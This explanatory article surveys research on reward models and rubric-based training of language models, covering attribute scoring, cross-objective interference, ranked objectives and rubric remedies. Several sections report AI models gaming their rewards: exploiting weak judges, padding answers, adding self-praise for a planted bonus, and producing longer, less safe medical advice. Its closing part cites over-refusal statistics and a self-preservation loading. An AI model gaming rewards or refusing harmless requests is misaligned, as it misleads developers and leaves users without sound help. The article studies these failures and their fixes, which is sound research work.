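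Giving a single evaluator a few correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts provided the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithm may be part of the reason, since an evaluator with the correct answer may give "Yes" a tiny probability when a response is wrong, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty. Correct answers are easy to obtain for school mathematics, but for open-ended questions a developer would need to find another reliable source of them.

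## Does scoring each attribute separately give a better reward?

Each reward model in an ensemble estimates the overall quality of an answer. A *multi-attribute reward model* instead scores each answer separately on attributes such as correctness and length. If a chatbot's answers get longer but no more correct, its developer can see this in the scores and give length less weight.

The developer first needs people's ratings of each attribute. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States rate 37,120 answers to about 10,000 prompts on five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. *Helpfulness* is the overall judgment. *Correctness* means the answer has all the relevant facts and no errors, and *coherence* means it is clear and consistent. *Complexity* is how much expertise it would take to write the answer, and *verbosity* is how much detail it contains.

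A language model then turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called *features*. Each attribute has its own *head*, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to predict a score. Training adjusts the features and the heads to bring these scores close to the ratings.

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer has to combine the scores. If the weights on the scores are fixed, the combined score has the same form as an ordinary reward model's. Suppose there are only two features, a and b, and the correctness head computes 2a + b while the coherence head computes a + 2b. Their average is 1.5a + 1.5b, which a single head could compute. Separate ratings can still help, but only by changing which features the model learns and how it weights them.

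ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, uses a small *gating network* to weight its attribute scores according to the prompt, so detail can count for more in an essay than in an answer to "What is the capital of France?" This takes a lot of data. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the amount at about 585,000 examples for ArmoRM's attribute heads and a million for its gating network.

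### When does a second score add information?

In the HelpSteer ratings, helpfulness correlates at 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. The four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²), so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points.

The share of variance that a second score adds is

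(r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores' correlations with helpfulness and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If correctness and coherence correlated at 0.4, coherence would add about 10 percentage points. Since it adds almost nothing, the two must correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Part of this may be a halo effect, but wrong answers may also really be harder to follow, and ratings from a single method can't separate these explanations.

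By the same calculation, verbosity and complexity correlate with correctness at only about 0.2 to 0.4. They contain plenty of information that correctness doesn't, but hardly any of it is about how helpful people found the answers.

A score that adds no information beyond the other scores on existing answers can still be useful during training. If a chatbot learned to pack all the right facts into an unreadable list, its correctness score would stay high and its coherence score should fall. But the coherence score will only catch the problem if it measures coherence itself rather than a general impression of the answer. To check this, a developer needs answers that differ in only one attribute.

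### Can the scores tell a wrong answer from a long one?

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, built from 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, and each answer comes in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. In one example, the wrong answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement, when it should say superposition. A reward model gave the right answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

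Liu and colleagues tested separate scores using Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large Nvidia model that scores several attributes. Ideally, right answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones at any length, and detailed answers would get higher verbosity scores whether they were right or wrong. The correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only for safety prompts, where one answer refuses the request and the other doesn't. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Nemotron's overall accuracy at picking the right answer was 87.5% on safety but only about 60% on mathematics and code, where guessing would give 50%.

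This is a single model, but Zhang and colleagues' comparison of nine reward models also suggests that separate scores give limited protection against style bias. On the hardest pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the two multi-attribute models were right 56.1% and 50.1% of the time. The other seven ranged from 44.0% to 53.0%.

An ordinary reward model may already contain information about attributes without scoring each one. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of existing reward models to predict the five HelpSteer attributes and harmlessness. Accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%, so the models differed greatly in what they had learned. The results for some other attributes are hard to interpret. For example, the classifiers for five reward models all got exactly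 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that they gave every answer the more common label.

### Learning from preferences and ratings together

Comparisons between two answers are plentiful but show only which answer someone preferred. Good attribute ratings, which show more about why, are scarce. Zhang and colleagues train a preference head and several attribute heads on the same features, so each kind of data can improve the features that the other uses. Their attribute ratings come from HelpSteer2, a later set of about 20,000 answers rated by people.

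They prove that, after such training,

average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. The proof assumes that the attributes' covariances with the preference score add up to at least zero. It doesn't require each one to be positive, so people could dislike verbosity, for example, as long as the other attributes made up for it. The guarantee is weak for the same reason, because an answer with a high preference score can have a low correctness score if its other scores are high enough. It is also only a lower limit. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, an answer with a preference score of 6 has an average attribute score of at least 2, and an answer with a preference score of 4 has one of at least 1. The second answer could still have the higher average.

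A second theorem shows that joint training lowers the error of both the attribute head and the preference head when the feature changes that move the attribute score also tend to move the preference score, because ratings of that attribute then help to estimate both scores. Zhang and colleagues assume positive correlations, but the relevant term in their proof is squared, so a negative correlation would work equally well. A more important assumption is that rating errors are random. If raters consistently overrate long answers, joint training can pass this bias on to the preference head.

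Joint training raised the attribute heads' accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.0% to 64.4% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 51.8% to 54.1% with a 2-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM on another benchmark using about a sixteenth of the data, although it started from a newer language model.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the improvement on RM-Bench to style scores. When two answers have the same style, their complexity scores should be about equal. In a model trained on ratings alone, the differences in complexity scores had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so differences in complexity scores could easily outweigh a real difference in quality. Joint training cut the variance to 0.11 for complexity, but only to 0.62 for helpfulness. The average gap in correctness scores between right and wrong answers rose from 0.00 to 0.43.

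They also trained chatbots against the preference heads. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's complexity and verbosity scores rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell, whereas all five rose with the jointly trained model. This comparison is biased toward the joint model, because the scores came from its own attribute heads, which share their features with the reward. Evidence from outside the joint model is better. A separate gold model's score kept rising during training, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, picked the chatbot trained with the joint model over the one trained with the ordinary model in 71% and 76% of comparisons in two setups.

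Adding attribute scores without joint training was less reliable. Averaging a preference model's scores with those of a separately trained attribute model made best-of-n results worse than using the preference model alone, because the attribute model was too weak.

### When one objective improves at another's expense

Even accurate scores can produce a bad chatbot if training raises the easy ones and lets the rest fall. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this *cross-objective interference*. They say it occurs when one reward improves while another falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range and by more than its usual fluctuations.

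In a small training step of size η, the probability of each answer changes by a factor of roughly 1 + η(s − s̄), where s is the answer's combined score and s̄ is the average score for that prompt. The average of any reward r therefore changes by about

η × Cov(r, s).

So correlation does predict the effect of optimization in a narrow sense. The formula holds even for a target quality that nobody has measured. But it uses the covariance among the chatbot's current answers to the same prompt, which changes as training changes those answers. The HelpSteer correlations instead pool answers to thousands of prompts. Correctness and brevity could correlate positively across prompts, because easy questions get short, correct answers, but negatively among the answers to one hard question.

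In an invented example, a chatbot's answers to a question get separate rewards for accuracy and conciseness. The rewards have variances of 0.04 and 0.09, respectively, and their covariance is −0.05. With equal weights, the covariance of accuracy with the combined score is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.005, so a training step makes the answers less accurate. If accuracy gets 60% of the weight, the covariance is 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.004, and a training step improves both rewards.

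Lu and Jiang tested ten ways of combining rewards on three small models, using mathematics problems. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model, only the plain sum with equal weights caused interference. The two model families differed in the same way at 7 to 8 billion parameters.

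The rewards for clarity and conciseness were simple rules. An answer counted as clear if it had a marked final answer and at least two numbered steps or words such as "first" and "then". It counted as concise if it was shorter than the average so far. This table shows results for one Qwen2.5 model after training on different rewards. Length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Length |
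|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.54 | 0.89 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| All three equally | 0.36 | 0.99 | 113 |

Rewarding accuracy also made the answers clear, presumably because working in steps helps solve the problems. Rewarding clarity did much less for accuracy. Compared with training on accuracy alone, training with all three rewards made the answers slightly clearer and much shorter, but a third less accurate.

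The covariance formula doesn't explain this loss. Accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, even though its covariance with the combined score was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the formula covering only one step at a time. But small steps that each raise accuracy should raise it overall, so something else must be involved. One possibility is that the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real update for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

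Their remedy is to increase a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.44, and answers lengthened from 116 to 189 tokens. The covariance never reached that target, so the method increased the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total. A developer might get much of the benefit by giving accuracy more weight from the start. On an instruction-following test, fixed weights equal to the method's average weights gave slightly lower compliance, 0.68 instead of 0.71, but a higher helpfulness score.

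The remedy also failed when a reward collapsed quickly. In a summarization task, with or without the remedy, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of the reference summary they covered fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

### Ranking objectives instead of adding them

In a weighted sum, enough brevity can make up for a wrong answer. A *lexicographic* order prevents this. It compares answers on the most important score first and uses the next score only to break ties, the way words are alphabetized. If correctness comes first, an answer with 6 for correctness and 2 for brevity beats one with 5 for correctness and 10 for brevity.

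*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) applies a version of this idea to a 30-billion-parameter model. The method first trains a specialist copy of the model for each reward. The main model then writes an answer, and the method checks the rewards in order of rank until one falls short. The model learns to imitate the specialist for that reward on that answer, except that the method removes any part of the specialist's correction that conflicts with higher-ranked specialists. An answer that passes every check does not change the model.

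On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the original model had an accuracy of 0.711. Training it on an equally weighted sum of rewards for correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness lowered accuracy to 0.559 and shortened the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily as each of the other two gave an accuracy of 0.700, still below the original. The ranked method reached 0.745 with two specialists, one for correctness and reasoning and one for conciseness, and kept 47% of the conciseness specialist's gain in conciseness.

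Most of that came from the first specialist, which had 39% of the gain by itself. Ranking two specialists was therefore only a little better than copying the more important one. Jang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gives no reward for reasoning quality or conciseness unless the final answer is correct. It kept 70% of the first specialist's gain in accuracy, compared with 103% for the ranked method, but each figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

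With four specialists, accuracy reached 0.748 and the correctness of the reasoning rose from 0.755 to 0.805, but the scores for checking the work and for efficient reasoning fell slightly. This drop is inherent to strict ranking, because later specialists act only on answers that have passed all the earlier checks. Assigning specialists to answers at random instead improved efficiency and conciseness much more, but accuracy fell below its starting level.

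Putting correctness first works well for mathematics problems because they have answer keys. The developer of the bicycle chatbot had only a grader that scored definite instructions as correct even when they were wrong. With that score ranked first, no other score could have offset the harm it caused.

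## Why can an AI model meet more criteria and give worse answers?

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key. For medical advice, research plans and other open-ended tasks, developers often use a *rubric* instead, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A judge checks each criterion separately, and the model's reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of the criteria.

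If a criterion describes something to avoid, the answer earns its weight by avoiding it.

Suppose a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) quotes parts of a 32-criterion training rubric for this question. The last four criteria in this table and their weights come from that rubric. The first criterion, its weight and both answers are invented.

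| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | No | Yes |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common | 7 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 44 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

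Abdominal pain after a crash can be a sign of internal bleeding, so the most important thing is to tell the user to go to a hospital. Only the short answer does this, but the long one gets the higher reward.

The judge in this example makes no mistakes, but real judges do. A real rubric may also leave out something important, such as a penalty for false statements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

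### When the judge gives credit too easily

They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical or science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel's marks did not influence the training.

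The *exploitation rate* is the share of new credit that the panel rejects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge counted as met but had not counted at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members considered unmet.

| Exploitation rate | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
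| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the model isn't exploiting more of the judge's errors. If one check finds 10 wrong new credits and 16 right ones, the share is 38%. If real improvement then slows and a later check finds 10 wrong and 5 right, the share rises to 67%.

The rewards are clearer evidence. With the weak judge in medicine, that judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, while the reward according to the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The model trained with the weak judge still ended with a higher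 HealthBench score than the untrained model, but the training after step 200, more than half of the total, had not improved it further.

Comparing the judges with human experts would have given little warning of this. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, the weak judge scored 76.3 against medical experts' marks and the strong judge scored 80.2, so a developer might reasonably have chosen the weak judge because it was cheaper.

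The 53,447 wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer didn't state. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a direct test for such errors, which removes the evidence that a criterion requires and checks whether the judge still gives credit.

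In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known flaw in the reward to study judge error alone. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The model exploited the flaw in six of eight settings. Ordinary training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

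In the instruction-following task, the model began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favored words were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers, while self-praise was less common in successful ones. The other settings followed the same pattern. A flaw that only slightly lowers the correlation between reward and quality may therefore be one of the first that training exploits.

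Using a strong panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it).

If the typical probability of a token is 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.8, or about −0.22. The gap approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Within each run, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Nothing in the weak judge's reward indicated that training should stop.

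The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the medical rubrics, about twice the best score it reached without them after training with the weak judge. Since the model could already write most of the required content, much of what it had to learn was which points to include. But the gap between scores with and without the rubrics only measures how closely a model follows the rubric. During training with the strong judge, this gap kept improving until the end, although the answers had other problems.

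### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three panel models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

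| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The researchers trace this to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Advice to see a doctor and similar safety notes rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers became almost three times as long.

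It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead, so the criteria can miss many of those ways. This resembles the theorem about omitted attributes, in which optimizing a reward sacrifices the attributes it leaves out.

The trained model's factual correctness may have fallen because it wrote much longer answers with about the same rate of errors. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of criteria met. The rating scale counted errors, so an answer with one or two scored higher than one with three or four. A longer answer with more false claims can still be worse for a patient, even if the share is the same.

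The judges without rubrics weren't neutral either. They were instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, and unnecessary material lowers the score on two of the five qualities they rated. Judges with other instructions might have valued completeness more.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They connect the smaller effects there with HealthBench's criteria, which give 22.5% of the weight to what an answer should avoid. Those criteria can't explain the smaller fall in the rating, because the model wasn't trained on them and the judges who gave the rating didn't see them. The researchers ran each training setup only once and describe the link between the rubric's balance and the decline in quality as a correlation.

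### Adding up the criteria

Another explanation, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is that the problem comes from adding up points across criteria. An answer that misses the most important criterion can make up the lost points by meeting easier ones, as the long answer about the car accident does.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and two medical scores. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether emergency advice is clear and easy to find. Training on the plain sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

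The researchers could see part of the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer.

Their remedy, *ProRubric*, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets everything in the description. Each description also has a *failure clause*, so for the car accident, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

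This table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked all the answers, and the figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
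| Sum, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, weak KL penalty | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| Sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
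| ProRubric, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 did about as well as ProRubric. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did too, so the strict all-must-hold rule isn't essential. In all these successful versions, the judge doesn't score each criterion alone.

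The length control is not fully convincing because it cut the answers by 42% but still left them more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strong KL penalty brought the answers close to their original length and restored most of the appropriateness, but the model learned much less. A KL penalty worked better when combined with ProRubric. With the penalty at a quarter of the strong setting, the combination scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

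The training material alone did not cause the worse answers. A model that only imitated a public collection of answers, each the best of six according to a rubric, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about 35 for coverage. It beat ProRubric on appropriateness and roughly matched it on coverage. Picking the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric far less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do, although the quality of the model that wrote those answers may also have mattered. However, the imitating model lost 5.7 points on a medical examination benchmark.

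### What an all-must-hold group rewards

Let p be the chance that the model's answer meets a given criterion. Under a plain sum, raising that chance by a small amount δ raises the expected reward by

δ × (weight of the criterion / total weight),

whatever happens with the other criteria. The model therefore gains most by working on whichever criteria are cheapest to meet for their weight, as in the earlier comparison of studying and cheating.

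In an all-must-hold group, the answer earns the weight of the whole group or nothing. If the criteria are independent, the chance of earning it is the product of their separate chances. Raising one of them by δ then adds

δ × (weight of the group / total weight) × (product of the other chances in the group).

Suppose the first two criteria for the car accident form a group with 20 of the 44 points. The model has a 0.2 chance of sending the user to emergency care and a 0.8 chance of listing warning signs. Under the sum, raising either chance by 0.1 adds 0.023 to the expected reward. In the group, the same increase adds 0.009 for the warning signs and 0.036 for emergency care. Improving on the criterion the model usually misses now raises the expected reward four times as much as improving on the one it usually meets.

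Grouping doesn't solve the whole problem, though. If the other three criteria form a second group, the long answer completes it and gets a reward of 0.55, while the short answer completes neither group and gets 0. The long answer is dangerous and still gets the higher reward, but adding the emergency advice to it would now raise its reward by 0.45 instead of 0.23. The reward still adds up the groups, so extra material can still increase it, which is probably why ProRubric's answers were three times as long as the untrained model's.

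Large groups have a different weakness. In a group of ten criteria, each with a 0.6 chance of being met, the product of the other nine chances is about 0.01, so improving one criterion barely raises the reward. The researchers saw something similar when they rewrote the whole rubric as a single group. About two-thirds of the time, all the answers to a prompt got the same reward. Training relies on comparing answers to the same prompt, so the model learned nothing in those cases. Appropriateness was as good as with ProRubric, but coverage was lower, at 33.5.

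### Why writing improved while medicine got worse

The same researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing, and scored answers in all four domains on general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids repetition. They also measured how much two edits to the untrained model's answers raised the plain sum.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
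|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine is the only domain where naming things was rewarded substantially, which may be why its answers worsened the most. Many medical criteria require an answer to mention something, while a typical science criterion requires a derivation, not just a mention. In the writing domain, the reward for naming an item was too small to distinguish from zero.

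This doesn't explain why writing improved. Unrequested material was rewarded almost as much in writing as in medicine, and adding it made answers fail the repetition criterion more often than in any other domain. The paper suggests that writing models may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but in its own test the position made little difference. The untrained model scored lowest in writing, at 38.9 compared with 50.0 in medicine, so it had more room to improve. A request for a story or a report also leaves more room for useful extra material than a message from a worried parent. The rubrics also differed between domains, so four domains aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

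### Missing criteria or bad addition?

The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* support both diagnoses. When one criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user was added to the plain sum, appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost exactly what regrouping the original criteria achieved. Combining ProRubric with the extra criterion raised it to 43.1, so the two changes seem to fix partly different problems, though about 11 points of the loss remained.

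The result makes the extra criterion look somewhat better than it is, because its wording is close to what the physicians' criteria measure. The criterion also carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, so a minor addition to a long checklist might have a much smaller effect.

The idea that meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one has weaker support than the table of rewards suggests. If this were the main problem, tripling the weight of critical criteria should have helped, but it didn't. Regrouping also did little to make the key advice more valuable. Deleting that advice lowered the reward by 0.8 points with the original criteria in groups and 2.2 with ProRubric, compared with 0.9 under the plain sum. The reward for naming an item changed much more, falling from 7.3 points under the plain sum to −0.3 with the grouped original criteria and 2.2 with ProRubric.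 Regrouping may have helped mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

Judge error also contributed. The training judge was a cheap model, and the researchers used a closely related model to mark the finished answers. This second model passed the untrained model's answers on 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, and that share rose to about 45% after training on the plain sum. By the second model's marks, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The researchers didn't repeat the training with a strong judge, so we don't know how much regrouping would help once most of the judge's errors were gone. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a strong judge alone isn't enough.

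Whether the trained model's answers are rated better or worse than the untrained model's can depend on the judge. Two models compared the answers without seeing a rubric. In medicine, both chose the untrained model's answers more often, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where the judge's choice was consistent. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 1% of such pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length.

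### Dropping, linking and repairing criteria

Some remedies keep the sum but make its criteria harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards were comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, earns no reward on the steps that omit that criterion.

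The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the later part of training, dropping half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult HealthBench questions, and from 50.4 to 57.4 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. The scores still fell after their peaks, but more slowly. Without dropout, the ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5, so stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. But to know when to stop, developers need regular scores from a judge that costs about 20 times as much as the one used for training.

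On average, dropping criteria leaves the relative rewards of different answers almost unchanged and mainly adds noise, so it can't penalize something the rubric omits. It also works less well when criteria repeat one another. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes both 50% of the time, which improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers scored 27.0 on the HealthBench questions, worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

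A prerequisite graph addresses a different weakness of the sum. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence, for instance, if its facts are wrong. In the method that Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose, a language model first marks which criteria depend on others. If a criterion has one prerequisite, its credit becomes

p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

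where p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the score for its prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. For a strong prerequisite, λ is 0.2. With a score of 0.9 for using evidence and 0.3 for correct facts, the credit for using evidence falls from 0.9 to about 0.40.

On 500 HealthBench prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 with this method, compared with 56.7 with a plain sum and 54.6 when a failed prerequisite removed all the credit. The strict rule probably did worse because judges make mistakes, and one wrong mark can cancel credit that an answer deserved. This problem may affect ProRubric's groups less because the judge considers each group as a whole. The main results compare trained models only with one another, so they don't show whether the answers were better than the untrained model's. Lv and colleagues also acknowledge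 that a graph can't supply a missing criterion.

Repairing the rubric before training can help. In *Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), one language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

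The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. When the researchers trained three models with rubrics from five methods, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that adjusted for length or style. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the original rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. But the original rubrics also improved 14 of the 15 scores, so these runs don't show whether repairs would prevent a collapse like the one in medicine.

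## Do good behaviors in AI models rise and fall together?

A chatbot's developer wants it to be honest, refuse to help with crimes, resist manipulation and still be useful. AI models that do well on one test of ability usually do well on others. If good behaviors were related in the same way, the developer could test a few and estimate the rest. Even then, training one behavior might not improve the others.

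### One factor, three factors or none

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviors, such as protecting private information, accepting correction and not flattering users. They put each model under pressure in 904 scenarios, and another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the responses from 1 to 5. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, and the average correlation was 0.54. The first principal component accounted for 60% of the variance, and it was the only component that parallel analysis retained. Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, −0.11. They suggest that it conflicts with general alignment, but with 24 models a correlation that small can't be distinguished from zero.

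Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which tested 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and fitted well. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01 with truthfulness and 0.65 with contextual harm.

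One of the eight benchmarks checks for *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Models that did well on this benchmark tended to do badly on two tests of refusing harmful requests, with correlations of about −0.7. If two scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.7, their average has a variance of only 0.15, so a combined safety score would hide most of the difference between a strict model and a permissive one.

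A model can still improve at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones that look harmful, and another refuses 60% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The two models may differ only in how suspicious a request has to look before they refuse it. A model that was better at telling the two kinds of request apart could refuse 95% of the harmful ones and only 10% of the harmless ones.

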